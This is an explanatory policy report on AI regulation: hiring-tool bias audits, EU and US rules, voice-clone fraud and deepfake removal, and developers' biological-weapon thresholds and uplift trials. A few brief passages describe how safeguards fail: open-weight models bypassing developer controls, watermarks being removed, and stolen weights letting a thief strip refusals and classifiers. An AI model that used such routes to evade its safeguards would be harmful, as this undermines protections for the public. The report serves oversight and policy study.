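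The audits that employers published looked good, with nearly all of the 386 impact ratios above 0.8, although the paper's counts of the exceptions differ slightly. Wright and colleagues suspect that some employers withheld worse results. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Another employer removed a report that contained ratios below 0.8. Employers had a reason to hide low ratios, which can be used as evidence in lawsuits that cost far more than the city's fines, but none of this proves that they did.

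Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, spent 18 months collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, and 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier result because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, the chance of at least one low ratio would be 1 − 0.96²⁰, or 56 per cent. A single low ratio is therefore not proof of bias, because some will occur by chance.

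Several audits contained little or no information about real applicants. About 16 per cent of the audit reports used test data instead of hiring records, and some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Auditors who used hiring records could combine records from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

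Neither study could establish whether the law had reduced discrimination, because that would require comparable figures from before and after the law took effect, including from employers that publish none. The newest audits in the two collections date from 2024, so the ratios describe the tools of that time and could be higher or lower for the models that vendors have since built into hiring software.

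### How the city enforced it

The city could have checked these audits itself. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department identified one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

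The department otherwise waited for complaints. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department received only two complaints about such tools in two years, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. This low number is poor evidence that the tools were fair, because rejected applicants know only their own results and may not know that software produced them.

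The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more resources to do so. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who help it build cases. The comptroller had criticised the department for not consulting the city's technology office, and the new staff give it technical expertise of its own. However, Local Law 144 does not require employers to repair biased tools, so the department cannot use the law to make them do so.

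Any consequence for the bias itself has to come from ordinary discrimination law. Such consequences have become less likely at the federal level since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. The federal statutes have not changed and still cover automated decisions. Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New York wrote liability for unequal effects into its human rights law in December 2025. Since January 2026, an employer in Illinois violates civil rights law if its use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, and it may not use postcodes as a stand-in for a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

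Connecticut's new law addresses employers' incentive not to test their software for bias. An employer cannot use its software as a defense against a discrimination complaint, but a court may take into account that the employer tested it for bias (Sheppard, *The Machine Learning Curve*, 2026). An employer that tests and fixes its software may therefore be better off in court than one that never tested it. In New York City, by contrast, an employer that publishes a bad result mainly gives its opponents evidence.

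### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

Local Law 144 applies only to employers and employment agencies, although most employers lease their tools from vendors who hold the model and its training data. The EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the developer. Its high-risk category, which Fry (2025) summarises in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, includes AI used in employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. (General-purpose models have separate duties.)

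Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its developer must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. One requirement is a risk-management process that continues for as long as the system is in use. The developer identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the system changes substantially, the developer must repeat the conformity assessment.

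The Act also requires developers to train and test the system on data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and to check that data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must design the system so that a person can understand its limits and override it. Deployers must monitor how the system works, report serious incidents and assign competent staff to oversee it.

In the hiring example, the developer would have had to look for the effect of employment gaps before any employer bought the tool. But the Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and developers of hiring tools generally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The Act also requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which records whom a system might harm and what the deployer will do if that happens. This requirement applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public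 services, and certain lenders and insurers, so it does not cover most private employers.

These duties were due to start for hiring tools in August 2026. In May, EU institutions agreed to delay them. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the decision to growing concern about overregulation. The change became law on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Until then, there will be no results to show whether the duties reduce discrimination.

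Fry, who wrote before the delay, makes the more basic objection that any classification of risks involves judgements about whose interests matter, and that marginalised groups tend to lose out. New York City's 2 per cent rule is an example, even though officials had a sound statistical reason for it. Better data would help with part of the problem. For example, an auditor could combine several years of records until a small group had enough applicants to compare.

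### Rules for US federal agencies

US government agencies have their own rules for "high-impact" AI, set out in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. An AI system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as refusing someone a benefit.

An agency must test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment that covers data quality and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it, keep people in charge of it and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce these practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if the officer finds that following it would increase risk overall or seriously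 obstruct critical work.

The appeal goes further than Local Law 144, which gives a rejected applicant no right to have a person reconsider the decision. But the memorandum lets agencies judge their own systems and sets no numerical limit on disparities. An agency could find a ratio of 0.67 in a benefits system, record it in the impact assessment and decide that the remaining risk was acceptable. It could complete every step in the memorandum this way without reducing the disparity, though discrimination law might still forbid the result.

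### Colorado's repealed duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado came closest to requiring the repair that New York City left optional. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to assess their systems' impact and take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in employment, lending, housing, health care and several other areas. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then replaced the law before it took effect.

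The AI company xAI had sued the state in April. It argued, among other things, that the law would force it to change the output of its model Grok to suit Colorado's views, and that terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were unconstitutionally vague. The second argument has some practical force, whatever its legal merit. A developer with a duty to prevent discrimination needs to know which measure of fairness the state will apply, because it may be unable to satisfy every measure at once. The US Justice Department joined xAI's case and objected to the law's exemption for algorithms that aim to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

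On 27 April a judge suspended enforcement at the request of both xAI and the state, so the court did not rule on these arguments. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaigning group in Washington, called it unfortunate that officials had again delayed protection from "real and documented harms", according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May.

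DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Instead, an employer must tell people before it uses an automated tool that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the employer has 30 days to explain it and the tool's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Sheppard reports that the court's suspension also covers the new law and will last until the court decides xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to file that request, and the rules were still in draft when public comment closed in late October.

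A human review can help an applicant whose file contained an error. It is less likely to expose a pattern, because the reviewer looks at one application at a time, and each of the 120 rejections in the example's second group might look reasonable on its own. None of the new duties requires the employer to compare the groups. The employer could know from its own records that the ratio was 0.67, send every notice and explanation on time, and keep using the tool unchanged. Discrimination law would still apply, but someone would first have to obtain the figures and bring a case.

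## Limiting AI-enabled fraud and fake intimate images

Victims of fraud and fake intimate images usually know they have been harmed, even if they cannot tell whether AI was involved, whereas a rejected applicant may never learn that software discriminated against her. Most rules on fraud and fake intimate images therefore start with a victim's report and apply whether or not the criminal used AI.

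### One voice-clone scam, from recording to payment

Suppose a fraudster in the United States copies thirty seconds of a man's voice from an online video and clones it with an AI tool. He phones the man's mother, uses the cloned voice to pose as her son, and says he has had a car accident and needs $9,000 today. She sends the money to the account he names, and within hours the fraudster moves it abroad.

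The developer of a voice-cloning tool has the earliest chance to stop its use in fraud. It can restrict access to vetted customers, require proof that the speaker consents, or block suspicious requests. Bengio and colleagues note that criminals can bypass such measures by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

US telephone companies must authenticate caller ID, which makes it harder for the fraudster to display the son's number. But the companies do not check whose voice is on the line, and the fraudster can say he has borrowed a phone.

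The mother can hang up and call her son on the number she already has. This works whatever tool the fraudster used, but he has invented an emergency so that she won't stop to check. Listening more carefully probably wouldn't help, because in one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time.

The mother's bank can delay an unusual payment and ask her about it. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, alerted banks to fraud that uses synthetic media. It listed warning signs, such as identity photos that look altered, and asked banks to use a common term in their suspicious-activity reports so that investigators could find related cases. Most of the signs concern criminals who open or take over accounts, so they are more useful to the bank that holds the fraudster's account than to the mother's bank,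 which sees a genuine customer making a payment she wants to make.

Once a victim has paid, speed matters most. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) advises victims to ask their bank for a recall immediately and to file a complaint with the full transaction details, however small the loss. An FBI team can then ask the receiving bank to freeze the money, and can follow it to another account if it learns where the money went. In 2025 the team did this in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58 per cent.

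The mother's chance of recovering her money is probably much lower than that. The FBI received about a million complaints that year, roughly 260 for every incident in which the team tried to freeze funds. The money the team froze equalled about 3 per cent of all reported losses. A freeze only stops the money from moving, so the victim still has to get it back.

### Who bears the loss after the payment

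US law generally protects a bank customer when a thief makes a transfer from her account, but not when someone tricks her into making it herself. Unless the police or the banks recover the money, the mother bears the loss.

Since 7 October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to refund customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The sending firm may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

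Splitting the cost gives the receiving firm, which holds the fraudster's account, a reason to check who opens accounts and where money goes next. The rule also spares the mother from having to prove that the voice was a clone, which would be difficult, because she only has to show that someone deceived her.

The main objections to reimbursement are that people may take less care if they expect a refund, and that banks will pass the cost on to other customers. The deduction and the exception for gross negligence are meant to discourage carelessness. Both are weak incentives for someone who might lose £20,000, but few people would risk their savings on the chance of a successful claim. Other customers do bear some of the cost, but this spreads a loss that would otherwise fall on one person. Reimbursement does not recover the money from the criminal, and it reduces fraud only if it leads banks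 to stop more payments.

### US rules on impersonation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has a rule against impersonating a business or government body. The rule took effect on 1 April 2024. It lets the agency ask a federal court for civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation and for refunds, which a 2021 Supreme Court decision had made much harder to obtain.

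The rule does not cover a fraudster who impersonates someone's son, though the call to the mother is still a crime under ordinary fraud law. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, citing voice cloning as a reason. It also asked whether to forbid companies, including AI platforms, from supplying tools that they know or have reason to know will be used for impersonation. It dropped the proposal on suppliers in December 2024 after commenters criticised it as too broad, according to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Public Comment On Whether To Update Rule On Impersonation* (2026). The FTC later scheduled a hearing on the impersonation of individuals, but in autumn 2026 the rule still covered only the impersonation of businesses and government.

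Blessing, in *The FTC says its 2024 Impersonation Rule has secured*, reports that by late October 2026 the agency had completed 14 actions under the rule and obtained more than $80 million in redress. Americans reported losing nearly $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025, so two and a half years of redress equals about 2 per cent of one year's reported losses. This comparison somewhat understates the rule's effect, because the losses include scams outside its scope and a court order can also prevent further losses.

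On 24 September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on possible requirements for platforms to verify advertisers, screen their advertisements and remove confirmed scams. National Law Review's *Citing Growth of Impersonation Scams, FTC Considers Updating Rule* quotes the FTC's argument that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". Platforms may be able to detect scams more cheaply than each user can, but checks also take up honest advertisers' time and money, and the FTC has asked for evidence on those costs. The requirements would not help against scams made by direct phone call. National Law Review's *FTC Asks Whether Platform Ad Tools Fuel Impersonation Scams* notes that the agency has not proposed any rule text or imposed new duties.

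### The duty to remove intimate images

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without the consent of the person shown. The ban took effect immediately, and platforms were given a year to prepare before they had to remove such images.

That duty began on 19 May 2026. A platform must provide a clear way to request removal and take down the image and any identical copies it knows of within 48 hours of a valid request. A request must identify the image, include a signature and contact details, and state in good faith that the person shown did not consent. The requester does not have to prove the picture is fake. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* explains that the duty applies to services that mainly host users' content or that routinely publish such images, but not to email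 or broadband providers.

The FTC enforces the duty, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* argues that violations are easy to prove because one complaint showing a valid request and an image still online is enough. Before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X. On 20 May, the day after the deadline, Newsroom America reported that the agency had also sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to report a platform that has not acted after 48 hours.

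An image can spread widely in 48 hours, and the victim has to find it before that period begins. To stop copies, a platform can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file, and block later uploads with the same code. An ordinary hash changes if someone crops the picture, although some systems also recognise similar images. The Act does not require platforms to use or share hashes, but the FTC's chairman has asked them to consider doing so, sharing the hashes with StopNCII.org and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children so that victims don't have to start again on every site.

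Experts warned in *Take it down act notice removal social media deepfake* (2026) that the policy could do little to help victims and could facilitate censorship. The censorship concern follows from platforms' incentives. Suppose a moderator thinks a removal request has a 10 per cent chance of being valid. Ignoring it carries an expected penalty of up to about $5,300, while removing the picture costs the platform almost nothing, so the platform will remove it, even though nine out of ten such removals would be mistakes. Both warnings could prove correct if large platforms remove too much while the worst sites ignore the law. Counts of requests, refusals and successful complaints about wrongful removal would show how often each happens.

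Minnesota has gone further and banned "nudification" technology, which makes clothed people appear naked. The ban could prevent images that are never posted on a platform, which a duty to remove posted images doesn't cover. xAI, which also challenged Colorado's AI law, has sued to block the ban. Masnick (2026) condemns these apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A general image editor can also have many lawful uses, so a state that regulates the tool has to define the forbidden use much more carefully than one that responds to a particular image.

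### Labels, watermarks and provenance data

Some guidance recommends ways to make AI-generated content recognisable wherever it appears. One method is a watermark, a pattern that the generator embeds in a picture or recording and that software can detect. Another is provenance data, a record of a file's origin and edits. A camera can also sign a genuine recording with a secret digital key, so that any later change to the file invalidates the signature. A developer can keep a log of everything its model produces and check suspect content against it.

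Each method can fail. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled users can remove watermarks or deceive detectors, especially with open-weight models. Taking a screenshot removes provenance data, and the absence of this data proves little because most genuine pictures have none. Logs are hard to run at scale, people can evade them, and they raise privacy concerns because the developer has to record what its users generate. Combining the methods helps because a forger then has to defeat several of them.

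In a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, software that looks for traces of AI without a watermark performed about 50 per cent worse on deepfakes from real use than on standard test sets. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, ten of them with cloned voices, and its detector catches nine of the ten but also flags 2 per cent of genuine callers. It flags about 209 calls, of which only nine are fraudulent. A flag could justify asking the caller for another proof of identity, but not refusing service.

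Telling people that content is fake also has a limited effect. In another study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that participants correctly identified from 10.7 to 21.6 per cent.

Labelling works best when someone can check a file before acting on it, for example when a newspaper receives a video. Someone who gets a scam call in a faked voice sees no label. A label on a fake nude picture may stop viewers from believing it, but the picture still humiliates the woman it depicts. Watermarks could still help in both cases if investigators obtain the recording or image and can trace it to the service that made it.

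### What is known about the scale

People who filed complaints with the FBI's internet-crime centre reported losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The 22,364 complaints that contained information related to AI accounted for $893 million of these losses, or 4.3 per cent. The table compares AI-related losses with all reported losses for five types of fraud.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
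|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (false payment instructions to firms) | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false trust | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | 3.5% |

Investment scams account for about 70 per cent of the AI-related total. "Distress" scams, the type in the mother's case, account for just over $5 million, less than 1 per cent. They may be more common than these figures suggest, but a bank that focused on cloned family voices would miss most of the losses the FBI recorded. People over 60 lost $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

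The $893 million may understate or overstate the losses caused by AI. It could be too low because victims may not notice that a message or voice was AI-generated, and many never file a complaint. It could be too high because, as with cyberattacks, some of the frauds in complaints that mention AI might have succeeded without it. The FBI infers from the gap between AI-related and total investment losses that many victims do not realise AI was involved. That may be true, but the same gap would appear if most of those scams used no AI.

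The Consumer Federation of America gives a larger estimate of $6.3 billion for the cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) also reports the federation's estimate for all online crime, $148.2 billion. Both estimates are 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figures, so the federation seems to have applied one correction for unreported crime to both. The $6.3 billion would then be scaled up from the FBI's complaint data, not measured independently. It would be too low if victims overlook AI more often than they fail to report fraud in general, and too high if they report AI-related cases more often than other cases.

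The correction is very uncertain. Foster (2026), in *The FTC wants comments by Nov. 30 on forcing online platforms*, reports that the FTC thinks the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, about 15 times the losses consumers reported to the agency that year.

There is even less data on fake intimate images. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2 per cent (roughly 350 people) said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. This leaves out people who do not know that such images of them exist. Another survey found that 15 per cent of UK adults had seen pornographic deepfakes, and one study estimated that 96 per cent of deepfake videos are pornographic. These figures show that the abuse is widespread and falls mainly on women and girls, but not how many people become victims each year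 or whether the Take It Down Act has reduced that number.

Embarrassment and fear keep people from reporting AI-enabled fraud and fake intimate images, which helps explain the lack of systematic data that Bengio and colleagues describe. The total number of cases can remain uncertain by a factor of seven or more even when thousands of individual cases are beyond doubt.

### Correcting measures after each case

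Uncertainty about the number of cases is less of a problem here than it might be, because most of the duties fall on organisations that deal with individual victims. A bank can refund a customer and a platform can delete a picture without knowing how many other cases there are. These organisations can also learn from each case how to respond better to the next.

In March 2025 a fraudster sent false payment instructions to an older person in Missouri who was buying a property, and more than $1.3 million went to the wrong account. The FBI had the account frozen. In April a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank could recall it. The FBI does not attribute either fraud to AI, but banks could use the same procedure against a voice-clone scam.

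This kind of learning is slower when a criminal can easily start again. According to the FTC's notice, as cited by Mondaq, one platform removed an average of 151 advertisements per scam advertiser. Those removals did not stop the people responsible, which is a reason to verify advertisers before they publish anything. Some harm also cannot be undone, because deleting an intimate image does not make the people who saw it forget it.

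A bank that fails to detect a cloned voice can change its checks before the next call. AI developers cannot plan to learn from failures this way when the risk is that a model helps someone make biological weapons, because the first case could kill thousands of people.

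## Preparing for AI help with biological weapons

Under guidance on biological weapons, developers should act on what a model can do before anyone has misused it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its original policy on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, such as biological skill that could help someone create a weapon, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards.

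### From a route to harm to a safeguard

A developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and what they would need to succeed. Broadly, an attacker needs materials, skill and a way to avoid discovery. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the materials, a 1 in 50 chance of acquiring the skill and a 1 in 10 chance of escaping notice, and these chances are independent. The overall chance of success is then 1 in 5,000. An AI model that raises the chance of acquiring the skill to 1 in 10 raises the overall chance to 1 in 1,000. A model that only repeats what the attacker could find in a library leaves the overall chance at 1 in 5,000.

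The developer therefore looks for the AI ability that would supply what attackers most lack, which is usually expertise. In this example, even a perfect AI tutor would leave the attacker with a 1 in 100 chance of success, because the other two obstacles remain. Controls on materials still work no matter how much expertise the model provides.

The next step is to test for that ability. The cheapest test is an exam, in which the model answers biology questions by itself. Specialists can also question the model at length and judge how useful its answers would be to someone with bad intentions. The most informative and most expensive test is an uplift trial, which measures how much more people achieve with the model than with other available tools. Researchers randomly assign people to do a harmless stand-in task with or without the model. An exam can't measure uplift, because a novice may fail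 to ask for the right answer, recognise it or act on it.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its ordinary safeguards would no longer be enough. It also needs a warning point below the threshold, because models improve between tests. If exam scores rise by about 10 points from one test to the next, a model could pass the threshold before the developer sees that it has reached a warning point set only 5 points lower.

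Some safeguards limit what users can get from the model. The developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with separate AI programs called classifiers, monitor accounts, and give fuller access only to researchers it has vetted. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can remove the refusals and avoid the classifiers.

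Any of these steps can go wrong. The threat model may leave out a route to harm, the stand-in task may be easier or harder than the real one, and a safeguard that stops current tricks may soon fail against new ones. Without a stream of complaints to reveal such errors, the developer has to look for them, for example by paying outsiders to try to break its safeguards.

### The thresholds of three developers

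Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set two levels for this risk. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective 8 July), a model reaches the lower level if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The higher level concerns new weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist. Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists.

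OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) similarly distinguishes between High and Critical capability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has a "tracked" level for significant harm and a "critical" level for severe harm.

| Developer | Lower threshold | What it triggers | Higher threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
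| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Classifiers, vetted access for exempt users, continual attempts to break the safeguards, security controls | Replaces scarce specialists in developing new weapons | Protections at least as strong, over more uses; advice to policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Help for experts in creating new threats, or completing the work without people | The same, with safeguards during development too |
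| Google | Help for people with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of significant harm | Safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk | Help for the same people that adds expected harm on a severe scale | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended security level |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's recommended security level is meant to protect a model's weights from insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not from the most capable states. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be experts at stealing weights.

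A model that helped a well-funded team of scientists design a new weapon might cross Anthropic's higher threshold but neither of Google's, which mention only people with low to medium resources. Of the three frameworks, only OpenAI's requires safeguards at its higher level during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. Google requires adequate security for the weights before it develops such a model further, but requires the other safeguards against misuse only before release outside the company.

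The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. Google compares a model with a world that has no generative AI, OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic, for its higher threshold, with the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline matters because it captures small increases that accumulate across releases. If three successive models each multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.3, that chance ends up about 2.2 times as high as it was before the first model, even though no single increase looks alarming.

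According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, said in July that the company's models had not yet reached a critical level. She added that it would not launch a model that had reached such a level without appropriate safeguards. Google gives trusted researchers and governments earlier access, which it classes as low-risk. Its framework lets it skip the full assessment for these releases if an internal body accepts the remaining risk.

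### The EU's legal duties and NIST's unfinished draft

The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model is in this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure, and test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards.

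The amount of computing is easy to check and doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of its own model. But it is a crude guide to biological risk, because a small model trained on specialist data could be more useful to an attacker than a large general-purpose one. The European Commission can also designate models below the limit.

A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each signatory writes a framework, defines levels of risk and says which it would accept. Before putting a model on the EU market, it must decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it reports its reasoning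 to the Commission's AI Office.

The Code therefore uses the same method as the companies' own policies and still lets the companies set the limits. But a regulator can now ask a developer to justify its limits, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from August 2026. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices align with the Code and with California's law on frontier AI. It describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says that some of its internal practices go further than the law requires.

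American guidance on the same subject has stalled. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second draft of voluntary advice on general-purpose models that people could misuse. According to TrustThink's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the draft covers threat models, evaluation, deployment, monitoring, response and disclosure, and is mainly for the model's original developer. NIST took comments until 15 March 2025. Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the draft but asked NIST to add a recommendation on risk thresholds.

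NIST does not appear to have finished its guidance on managing misuse risk. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the guidance as in consultation, and Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still called it a draft in a March 2026 update. A developer can use it as a checklist, but it is not settled federal advice.

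### What the uplift trials found

Early studies found that AI models gave people little extra help with biological weapons. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism* cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 gave people only a marginal advantage over internet searches, and in 2024 NIST relied on studies with similar results. Most of these studies had people plan or look things up, so they could not show whether a model helps with hands-on work.

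Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet only. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. Nobody gave them written procedures or told them which supplies to use. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

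Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. In the easiest task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. If the models made no difference, a gap that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The model group also got further on average, and a higher share of its members completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

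The participants did not find the models especially helpful. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people using the models lost confidence in them, while those without access gained confidence in them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. On the task that required participants to choose the right genetic material, the models often gave wrong answers, which a novice would have had difficulty noticing.

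These results are weak evidence that the models gave no uplift, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

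They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the low completion rates. It estimated that a novice with a model is 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices would succeed at a task unaided, the central estimate is that 28 per cent would succeed with a model, with an interval from 15 to 52 per cent. The estimated probability that the models help at all was about 86 per cent.

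The trial may overstate what novices could do, because participants had an equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials and never combined the tasks into one project. It may also understate the risk, because participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and developers have since released better models and specialised biology tools. The average result could also miss a large benefit to a few unusually able people, who matter most if one success is enough. The researchers looked for groups that benefited more and found none, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

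The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, but neither controlled the design. The researchers registered their main analysis before they learned who had been in which group.

### Why "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards in May 2025, before the trial began. It had not established that the model crossed the lower threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. In July, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that can carry out tasks by itself. These decisions were behind the change that Bengio and colleagues recorded. Opus 4 was also one of the models in the trial, so Anthropic had added safeguards to a model that later produced no significant uplift in the main comparison.

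The decision and the trial result are compatible because they concern different questions. A rejected job applicant who sues has to show that a hiring tool treats people unequally, and if the evidence is inconclusive, she usually loses. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the developer has to produce the evidence, and inconclusive evidence counts against release without safeguards. Anthropic adopted this approach in October 2024, when it began requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from its thresholds.

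Suppose a developer's threshold were a doubling of a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task. The trial's interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect, so under the ordinary burden of proof a critic could not prove that the models help, and no safeguards would be required. The interval also includes a doubling, so under the reversed burden the developer could not prove that the models stay below the threshold, and strict safeguards would be required.

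When the burden of proof is on the developer, a poor test leads to more safeguards, which gives the company a reason to pay for a better test. But classifiers that block dangerous questions will also block some legitimate ones from biologists and doctors, and the model may not pose the danger that led the company to add them. These restrictions are easier to accept when vetted researchers can get an exemption, as Anthropic allows.

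The standard also becomes less informative as models improve, because developers can rule out less. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model. These statements concerned AI research and cyber capabilities, but it has also become harder to rule out that models have crossed the lower biological threshold, where Anthropic now plans to keep and improve its protections.

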